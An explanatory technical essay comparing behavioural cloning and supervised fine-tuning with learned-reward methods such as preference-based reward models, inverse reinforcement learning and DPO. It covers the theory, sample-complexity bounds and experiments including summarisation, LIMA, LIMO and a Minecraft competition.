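# When Imitation Beats Learned Rewards, and When Learned Rewards Win

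## What is being compared, and what makes a comparison fair

Imitation learning and reward learning are two ways to train a machine on a task when a good scoring rule is hard to write. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the machine learns to do what the expert did. In reward learning, the machine first learns a scoring function from human input, such as judgements about which of two attempts is better, and then practises until its own attempts score well. Engineers use both methods in video games, robotics and language models, often one after the other. Researchers still disagree about which method works better on which tasks, partly because many experiments do not test the two under comparable conditions.

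### A task as a series of decisions

Take the drive home from work. At each moment the driver sees the road and the traffic (the state), turns the wheel or presses a pedal (the action), and so brings about the next state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In a machine it is usually a neural network that gives every possible action a probability. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one attempt: a half-hour drive with ten decisions a second has a horizon of 18,000. A reward puts a number on each step, say a little for progress and a large deduction for a collision, and the return is the sum over the whole attempt. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected return of a policy π as

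$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big],$$

the average over the attempts that π would produce.

Writing text fits the same frame. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon as the maximum length of the answer. In text, the state and action fully determine the next state, because the model only appends a token, whereas the same steering action on a wet road can have different results.

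Rewards come from different sources. The points in a video game are a true reward. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one gives a checkable reward. A learned reward is a function fitted to human input, and it can be wrong.

### Three recipes

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats demonstrations, the step-by-step records of an expert at work, as ordinary supervised training data. Given n demonstrations, it picks the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable:

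$$\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\big(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\big)$$

Here $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step h of demonstration i. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that step, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The formula contains no reward. Foster and colleagues allow any expert, even a poor one, and measure success by how far the learner's return falls short of the expert's. BC needs only the recorded demonstrations, not access to the environment. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the demonstrations are written answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is closely related to BC.

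Preference-based reward learning starts from comparisons. A person looks at two attempts and says which is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought the method to deep neural networks, and found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's feedback sufficed for most of the tasks it tried. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability that a person prefers attempt $\xi_1$ to attempt $\xi_2$ to the difference between their rewards:

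$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2)=\sigma\big(r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that people choose the higher-scoring attempt 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Training adjusts r to maximise the sum of $\log\sigma(r(\xi^+)-r(\xi^-))$ over all recorded pairs, where $\xi^+$ is the attempt the person chose. This is an ordinary classification problem. Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The model also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality, which Swamy and colleagues call unreasonable when the data combine choices from many raters.

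Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations, as BC does, but fits a reward to them. *EvIL* (2024) states the problem as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi,f)$ is the return of π when f does the scoring. The learner makes some attempts. The algorithm then looks for a reward under which the expert outscores the learner, or, in the version of *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), outscores the learner's whole history of past policies. The learner trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. If the learner brakes later than the expert, a reward for early braking will separate the two, and the learner then practises braking early. The game ends when no permitted reward separates them any longer. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe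 the same search in terms of costs, low for the expert and high for everyone else, and point out the price: many IRL algorithms run reinforcement learning over and over in an inner loop.

### Optimising the learned reward

Once there is a reward, reinforcement learning takes over. The policy produces attempts, the reward scores them, and the algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. A learned reward is only trustworthy on attempts that resemble its training data, however, and a policy under optimisation drifts away from those. The standard remedy is a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

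$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

for prompts x and answers y that the policy itself writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved, and β sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already trained language models this way. For a single summary, Stiennon and colleagues subtract $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ from the score, so an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start loses 2.3β. They give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to what the reward model saw in training.

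In their experiment $\pi_0$ was the SFT model, so the comparison was between SFT alone and SFT followed by a further stage, not between imitation and reward learning in pure form. Most comparisons in language have been of this kind.

### What else changes between the two sides

The summarisation study changed several things at once. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The feedback models began as those supervised models and then optimised a learned reward, fitted to paid labellers' comparisons from a collection of nearly 65,000. People preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. But the feedback models were also trained using thousands of hours of careful new human work, and Stiennon and colleagues say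 that cost kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised models. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. Finally, the study used labellers' preferences both to train the feedback models and to judge the two methods.

Unequal data are common elsewhere too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used about 12,700 training prompts for SFT, 33,200 for the reward model and 31,100 for reinforcement learning. Labellers wrote most of the SFT prompts, while customers wrote most of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. In robotics, *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) gave BC as many demonstrations as its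 own method, and BC's were expert while its own method's were flawed. But the reward learner also had pairwise preferences, and needed 6,525 of them to reach 80% success on one of the two tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, the imitation baseline had only demonstrations, while the reward learner also had up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them generated from the game's true score, and 50 million steps of play.

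Open competitions are even harder to interpret. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Minecraft contest in which human judges compared videos of the entries. The winning team combined an imitation-trained navigation policy with hand-written subtasks and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The third-placed team had built a reward model that predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy, but its labels came from automatic rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to a machine's, rather than from human judgement. Optimising the predicted reward brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone. Its entry should therefore be counted as a result for imitation, not reward learning.

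The kind of human input, its amount, access to the environment, and what the method fits tend to vary together. The table shows which of these vary in each of four common designs.

| Design | Kind of input | Amount of input | Access to the environment | What the method fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC against preference-based reward learning | Differs: demonstrations against comparisons, often with demonstrations as well | Usually differs | Differs: only the reward learner practises | Differs: a policy, against a reward and then a policy |
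| BC against IRL on the same demonstrations | Same | Same | Differs: usually only IRL practises | Differs: a policy, against a reward and a policy |
| BC against offline reinforcement learning with the true reward | Same records, but one side also sees their scores | Same number of attempts | Same: none | A policy on both sides, often with estimates of future return on one; no learned reward |
| SFT against reinforcement learning with a checkable reward | Differs: written answers against a checking program | Usually differs | Differs: only one side trains on its own attempts | A policy on both sides; no learned reward |

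### What each design can show

Comparing BC with preference-based reward learning shows whether the whole package of preference comparisons, reward model and practice beats BC on the demonstrations already in hand. It doesn't show which part of the package is responsible for any improvement. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same hours of human labour and use BC's hours to collect more or better demonstrations. The summarisation study doesn't include this experiment.

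When BC and IRL share their demonstrations, an advantage for IRL can come from practice in the environment or from the kind of function each method fits, but not from extra human information. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a common version of IRL that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in text generation, this version has the same solutions as maximum likelihood, BC's own objective, provided the likelihood search covers only policies that are optimal for some permitted reward. A gap between the methods on such a task therefore points to the restriction on policies or to how well each optimisation ran. In practice, the methods being compared usually differ in other ways too. The second-placed Minecraft team used an IRL method with no human input beyond the demonstrations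 and averaged 0.61 on the contest's normalised scale, against −0.21 for the organisers' BC baseline. But its network also had a memory of earlier steps, which Shah and colleagues describe as a significant factor in success on one of the four tasks. Experiments that use only demonstrations also cannot test rewards fitted to comparisons.

Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recorded attempts, with a score for each step. Neither it nor BC may try anything new, so comparing them isolates the value of knowing which recorded actions turned out well. When the scores come from the true reward, they contain no fitting errors, but the policy can still exploit errors in the estimates of future return, such as overrated actions that the records do not contain. A learned reward would add its own errors, so a win for offline reinforcement learning with the true reward shows only what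 a learned reward could do with the same records if it matched the true one. The term "RL" also does not always include offline methods. Jiang and colleagues reserve it for training on the model's own fresh attempts and leave offline reinforcement learning out of their survey, so conclusions about "RL" from one literature may not apply to the other.

The slogan that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning that uses a checkable reward. This comparison, too, involves no learned reward. It tests whether training a model on its own scored attempts works better than having it copy somebody else's answers, and recent work suggests that differences in the amount of data have confounded even that test. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that reinforcement learning had been training on eight times as many attempts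 as SFT. With the totals matched, SFT generalised about as well, and with a carefully mixed dataset it did better. However, 90% of the best mixture came from the RL-tuned model, so part of SFT's success came from copying what reinforcement learning had produced. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also attributes many of SFT's reported weaknesses to narrow training data rather than to its objective. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced SFT's poor transfer from mathematics to other subjects under a short training schedule, but got a different outcome when training ran longer.

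Swamy and colleagues, who also worked on summarisation, ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They trained one policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy and used the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO training. The optimiser, its settings and the number of training steps were identical. GPT-4o still judged the policy trained with the learned reward to be better. Both policies learned from preferences, so the experiment isolates the effect of using a reward model but doesn't show how either policy would compare with one trained on equally costly demonstrations.

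## The case for imitation: copying well is enough

The simplest position in this debate is that a machine does not need a reward if it copies a competent expert closely enough. If its attempts look like the expert's, they will receive about the same reward, whatever the true reward is. For a long time, the main objection was the theoretical one that small copying errors should build up on long tasks. A 2024 proof removed much of that objection, and experiments with language models have produced strong behaviour from a thousand demonstrations or fewer.

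### The quadratic objection

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation violates this assumption, because the learner's actions affect its later inputs. For example, if a model trained to copy an expert driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it is somewhere the expert never drove. The training data therefore contains no examples of steering back, and the model's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

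A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose every step pays at most 1, and the clone has a probability ε of choosing wrongly in the states that the expert visits. In the worst case, the first mistake forfeits all the reward from that step on. A first mistake at step h then costs up to H − h + 1, and the expected loss can reach about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

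With an error rate of one in a thousand, the loss is about 5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task and about 20 out of 200 on a 200-step task, so doubling the horizon quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell therefore proposed two algorithms that train over several episodes of interaction. This idea later led to DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches.

### A bound for whole attempts

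Foster and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that supplied the definition of return above, proved that BC can avoid the quadratic growth without any change to its usual objective. Up to constants, their bound for a deterministic expert is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}})\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The left side is the regret, which is the clone's shortfall against the expert. Π is the set of policies available to the learner, |Π| is the number of policies in it, n is the number of demonstrations, and R is the range of the total reward. The horizon H does not appear explicitly, but it can affect R. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the regret grows in proportion to the horizon. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, as when a mathematical answer is graded, then R is 1 regardless of the number of steps.

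The proof starts from the formula that BC already maximises. The probability of a complete record under a policy is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P^{\pi}(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+C.$$

C is the environment's contribution, which is the same for every policy. BC with logarithmic loss therefore picks the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, and each demonstration counts as one independent sample of a whole attempt.

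The rest of the argument is easiest to follow when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Take a candidate that disagrees with the expert at least once in a fraction ρ of the expert's attempts. The probability that n demonstrations fail to expose any disagreement is

$$(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-\rho n}.$$

One disagreement rules the candidate out, because the candidate gives the expert's action zero probability and so has infinite loss. The expert's own policy is in Π and has zero loss, so BC always picks a candidate that fits every record. Adding up the survival probabilities of all the bad candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/n remains. Until the first disagreement, the clone and the expert make the same attempt. The fraction ρ is therefore the chance that the clone departs from the expert when it acts alone, and departing lowers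 its reward by at most R. Multiplying that chance by R gives the bound.

Suppose a task has H = 100, up to 1 point per step and log|Π| = 10, which corresponds to about 22,000 candidate policies. For a regret of 1 point out of 100, the new bound requires 100 × 10 / 1 = 1,000 demonstrations. A direct check gives a similar figure. A candidate that departs from the expert in 1% of attempts has about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 demonstrations, so roughly one such candidate would survive, and with a few more demonstrations probably none would. The older analysis gives a bound with an extra factor of H, RH log|Π|/n, which requires 100,000 demonstrations. If the task grows to 1,000 steps and the target stays at 1% of the maximum return, the old requirement rises to a million while the new one remains at 1,000.

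The difference comes from how much of the data each analysis uses. Per-step counting shows from n demonstrations that the average error rate per step is at most about log|Π|/n. But if attempts are 100 steps long, an average of 1% could describe a driver who does everything wrong in one attempt out of 100, or one who makes exactly one mistake in every attempt. Because the average doesn't distinguish these cases, the proof has to allow for a mistake in every attempt, so it multiplies the error rate by H. The complete records rule that case out, since a driver who errs in every attempt contradicts the first demonstration.

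With deterministic policies, choosing a candidate that makes no error on any recorded step would work as well as choosing by likelihood. Logarithmic loss matters when policies choose at random. If a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.51 at every step, its most likely action is always correct, so an error count based on that action would be zero. But its chance of completing 100 steps without departing from the expert's actions is below one in 10²⁹. Its summed logarithmic loss is 67, which correctly identifies it as a poor copy. For such policies, Foster and colleagues measure the distance between the distributions of whole attempts with the squared Hellinger distance, which also shrinks in proportion to log|Π|/n.

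They also proved that, without more assumptions about the policy class, interactive access to the expert during training cannot improve on this result in the worst case. So the quadratic objection, in its general form, doesn't show that BC is the wrong method for long tasks.

### What the bound assumes

The policy class Π has to contain the expert's policy. If the camera misses something the human driver can see, this condition may fail, and more data from the same camera won't fix that.

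The policy also has to share its parameters across time steps, as neural networks normally do. If the learner instead fits a separate policy for each of the 100 steps, each chosen from its own set whose size has a logarithm of 10, then log|Π| rises to 1,000 and the learner again needs 100,000 demonstrations.

Random behaviour by the expert makes the problem harder as well. The leading term of the bound becomes

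$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. If they hardly affect it, the fast rate survives. In the worst case σ² is as large as R², and the example again needs about 100,000 demonstrations.

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a log|Π| of nearly 80 billion, so the theorem's bound, taken literally, guarantees nothing about such a model after a thousand demonstrations. The successes in language therefore need another explanation, and the most plausible is what the network learned before it was trained on the demonstrations.

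### Practical advantages

BC trains on successful behaviour from its first update, so it doesn't have to find that behaviour by trial and error. A robot can learn from recordings without crashing into anything. The training data also stay fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning each change to the policy changes the attempts it learns from next. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for training models to reason step by step, names unstable optimisation as a weakness of reinforcement learning used alone.

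BC also uses no learned reward, so the policy can't exploit errors in one, but it copies the expert's bad habits along with the good ones.

Without a reward, however, it is harder to tell when to stop training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did not correlate with the quality of their model's answers. They therefore chose among saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

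### How few demonstrations language models need

LIMA was the first prominent test of how well a model could perform after training on a small set of demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They drew 750 of the pairs from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They used neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

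Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with a learned reward from human preferences, and in 43% against GPT-4. Both competitors were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's, so these results don't isolate the effect of a learned reward. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because it started from the same pretrained model as LIMA. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 demonstrations, and raters tended to prefer LIMA.

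In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, as judged by ChatGPT. More varied prompts also helped, but more examples of the same kind did not clearly help. Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis".

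Competition mathematics seemed a harder test of imitation than everyday questions, where copying style might be enough. In 2025, researchers applied the recipe to mathematics using s1K, a dataset of 1,000 difficult and varied questions with step-by-step reasoning taken from a Google model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits the experiment. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model matched or beat OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on several tests. It scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait".

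In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 800 examples. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small model could solve within four attempts. Of the rest, they kept the 2,125 that a stronger model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. They sampled solutions from three reasoning models and scored them by length and by the frequency of words that suggest checking, tentative exploration or logical connection. The 800 highest-scoring problem-solution pairs became the training set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the same starting model is trained on this set and on two much larger ones.

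| Demonstrations | Number | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |

OpenThoughts is the more informative comparison because its solutions also came from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. LIMO's lead on AIME amounts to only about four of 30 problems, but the gap across all ten tests is harder to dismiss. An earlier version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a score of 44.6 for the 817-example model on the 2025 exam.

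Later work suggests that repetition explains part of the success of small datasets. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many times the model saw each demonstration. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% accuracy on two years of AIME and a graduate-level science test after one pass over 51,200 demonstrations, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Much of the difference seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. It finished only 24% of them within the length limit after the single pass, against about 89% after 32 passes. Ye and colleagues trained on their 800 examples 15 times, so repetition may have helped LIMO too.

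Too much repetition could hurt performance. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, improved from 8.4% with one pass to 29.1% with eight, then fell to 12.4% with 128. Extra data could still help. When a good teacher model wrote the demonstrations, a larger training budget raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%, but with a weak teacher, that share fell from 54.0% to 49.5%.

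Choosing the demonstrations is also requiring less computation. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) describes a way to identify difficult examples from their first 100 tokens of reasoning and varied ones from their first 1,000. On medical and mathematical tests, the method beat existing selection methods by up to 1.7% while using tokens 91% more efficiently.

### Where the skill comes from

These results depend heavily on the model being fine-tuned. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, 47 points below the newer one. They attribute the gap to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. *Continually self-improving AI* goes further, concluding that the reasoning ability must already be latent in the pretrained weights. If so, a thousand demonstrations are enough to bring out a skill the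 model already has, but may not be enough to teach it a new one.

Researchers disagree about that last point. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests the model was copying a format. Kopiczko and colleagues found that solutions with wrong final answers often worked as well as correct ones or better. After 16 passes, the wrong solutions led to a score of 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% for the correct ones. They suggest the wrong solutions may come from harder problems. Other studies in the survey find that SFT increases the number of problems a model can solve when it gets many tries, which is hard to explain as formatting alone. Yu and colleagues caution that much of this literature is correlational because, for example, longer demonstrations often also differ in difficulty and in the teacher that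 wrote them.

The theory above does not settle the matter either. It explains success by how closely the learner's distribution of attempts matches the expert's. But in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept rising while the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse, so by that measure the models were imitating their teacher less closely. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the mechanism as an open problem.

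The reasoning results are limited evidence that imitation can replace reward, because reward helped produce the demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1, one of LIMO's teachers, learned its long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and imitation then passed the skill on efficiently. Ye and colleagues also relied on known correct answers to measure how hard each problem was. LIMA can more plausibly be called imitation of people, but Zhou and colleagues describe writing varied prompts and rich answers as laborious. Their 13 safety-related examples also left gaps. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

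Many supporters of imitation now argue for relying on it mostly rather than entirely. Yu and colleagues describe a proposal to emphasize SFT more and use reinforcement learning for light refinement. They also cite Limozin and colleagues, who found that software bugs had inflated the reported advantage of some more elaborate combinations; after corrections, plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best. In models that reason about images, however, SFT before reinforcement learning can help a weak starting model but harm a strong one.

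## The case for learned rewards: judging is simpler than doing

The argument for learning a reward is that it can be simpler than a policy. A policy for driving home needs a response to every junction, pedestrian and patch of ice, while a reward for the same trip may need little more than arriving soon, staying in lane and hitting nothing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward from optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. If roadworks close a street, the correct turn changes at many junctions, but the reward stays the same and reinforcement learning can use it to find the new route.

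A compact target should also take fewer examples to learn. In the bound for BC above, the number of demonstrations grows with log|Π|, so a learner that could fit a reward from a much smaller class, then work out the policy by practising, might need fewer demonstrations. But with language models, the reward class is not obviously smaller. Engineers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score.

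### Why a reward model should add nothing

Swamy and colleagues began with the puzzle that fitting a policy directly to human comparisons should work at least as well as training it with a reward model fitted to them. The reward model cannot add information to the comparisons, and may lose some. Training the policy with it adds no new human judgements either, because the reward model scores the policy's attempts.

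They proved that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end in the same place. The proof relies on the fact that every policy can serve as a reward model, if it scores an attempt by the log-probability it assigns to it:

$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_{h}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h).$$

Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry model gives a way to train the policy on comparisons: make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO does this, except that it measures each probability relative to the starting policy. The reward-first route fits a separate function r and then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. If any policy is allowed, the solution for a prompt x is

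$$P(\xi\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{r(\xi')}}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people prefer A to B 73% of the time. The reward model learns a difference of 1 between them, and the formula then gives A a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Direct training sets log π(A) − log π(B) to 1, which also gives A 73%. The two methods produce the same policy whenever the reward models can represent exactly the same set of scoring functions as the policies. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of the best-fitting policy, and optimising it returns that policy.

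The theorem holds for any amount of preference data and any coverage, but it assumes perfect optimisation and matching policy and reward classes. When training penalises moving away from the starting policy, learning a reward first and then optimising it gives the same result as DPO, provided the policy class also contains the best policies that an unrestricted search would find.

### The reward model wins anyway

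The summarisation experiment described earlier comes close to these conditions, since it used matched optimisers and a reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO. Swamy and colleagues report how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones across three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
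| SFT, then DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the comparisons | 52.2% | not reported |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs chosen by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, DPO on human comparisons, then DPO on pairs chosen by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When training started from the SFT model, using the reward model added about 6 points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, an extra round after ordinary DPO added 9.6 points without any new human judgements. The evaluation used 600 prompts, so the difference between 60.8% and 59.4% means little. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its survey of earlier work, with much stronger results when DPO collects new pairs from the updated model in each round than when it uses a fixed set.

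Swamy and colleagues then looked for explanations. The policies might have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o in particular rates highly, but the extra round also improved the training objective, which is calculated without GPT-4o. Another possible explanation was that DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting point when the data cover few of the possible answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but both sides of their experiment used the same penalty and the gap remained.

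Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that extra samples make optimisation easier even when they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already has only one solution.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data by replacing the human comparisons with GPT-4o's judgements of pairs that all came from the SFT model. An extra round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy, but when training started from the SFT policy, learning a reward model first only roughly matched DPO. That leaves some room for the view that feedback on the learner's current attempts is valuable in itself, although Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model fitted to old data can only pass on information already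 in those data.

The last candidate explanation was that reward models handle unfamiliar answers better. The separate reward model picked better summaries from batches of samples, but it was also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. A policy's log-probabilities were less accurate on those comparisons, and DPO's version of them was the least accurate. So better handling of unfamiliar answers can't be the whole explanation.

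### A simple judge and a smaller search

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation called the generation-verification gap, which is that judging an attempt is simpler than producing a good one. They illustrate it with a maze. A learned reward only has to capture that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, and comparisons between many different routes can teach this. Learning a policy directly requires enough data to determine which way to turn in every cell.

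A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a maze has 400 cells, one route between any two cells, and four possible moves in each. There are 4⁴⁰⁰, or 2⁸⁰⁰, ways to assign a move to every cell, but only 400 possible goals. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so picking out one assignment with no other knowledge takes at least 800 comparisons, while nine could be enough to pick out the goal. A learner that knows the goal and can explore the maze can work out the moves without further human help.

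Almost all of the 2⁸⁰⁰ policies wander aimlessly. About 400 of them are the best way to reach some goal, and a learner that searched only those could fit a policy directly from as few comparisons as the reward model needs. But to find those policies, it would have to solve the maze for every goal. Reinforcement learning solves the maze only once, for the goal the reward model has identified.

Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result. If the reward model comes from a set of simple rewards, and reinforcement learning finds the exact optimal policy for that model, then this policy fits the comparisons best among all policies that are optimal for a reward in that set. Learning a reward first therefore searches a smaller set of policies than DPO does, even though both start with networks of the same size.

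This explanation also assumes that a large network can learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one. Swamy and colleagues cite research suggesting that gradient descent and common network designs favour simple functions. They do not prove that this happens in their reward models, but they find that reward model size matters little for judging summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

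It may seem odd that a policy should be harder to learn than a reward when each determines the other. The reason is that a language model has to score every next token before it has seen the rest of the answer. For the optimal policy, that score is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{\xi\ \text{continuing from}\ (s,a)}e^{r(\xi)},$$

where the sum covers every way of finishing the answer after token a. The reward model only has to judge the finished answer. Getting from the reward to Q means solving the reinforcement learning problem, while getting from the policy to Q only takes a logarithm. DPO therefore has to learn the more complicated object directly from the comparisons, even though its training formula looks like that of a reward model.

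### Two tasks without the gap

If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than doing. Swamy and colleagues built two tasks to test this.

In one experiment, the model wrote summaries of at most two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of the usual 53. With so few tokens to plan ahead for, the policy should be about as simple as the reward. GPT-4o supplied the preferences and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. Training the DPO policy for another round with the learned reward model raised its win rate by about 1 point at most.

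The other task made the judge more complicated. Swamy and colleagues labelled the training pairs and evaluated the policies with ROUGE-L, a computed score that measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. Reproducing this score requires knowing the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knows it can write it out. They still fitted a reward model to the pairs and optimised the policy against it, but this extra round brought no gain. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

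For comparison, the advantage was usually 10 to 12 points in an experiment that trained both methods on different fractions of the human comparisons. The gaps in the main results above are smaller, at 4.5 to 9.6 points depending on the model and starting policy, but still well above 1 point.

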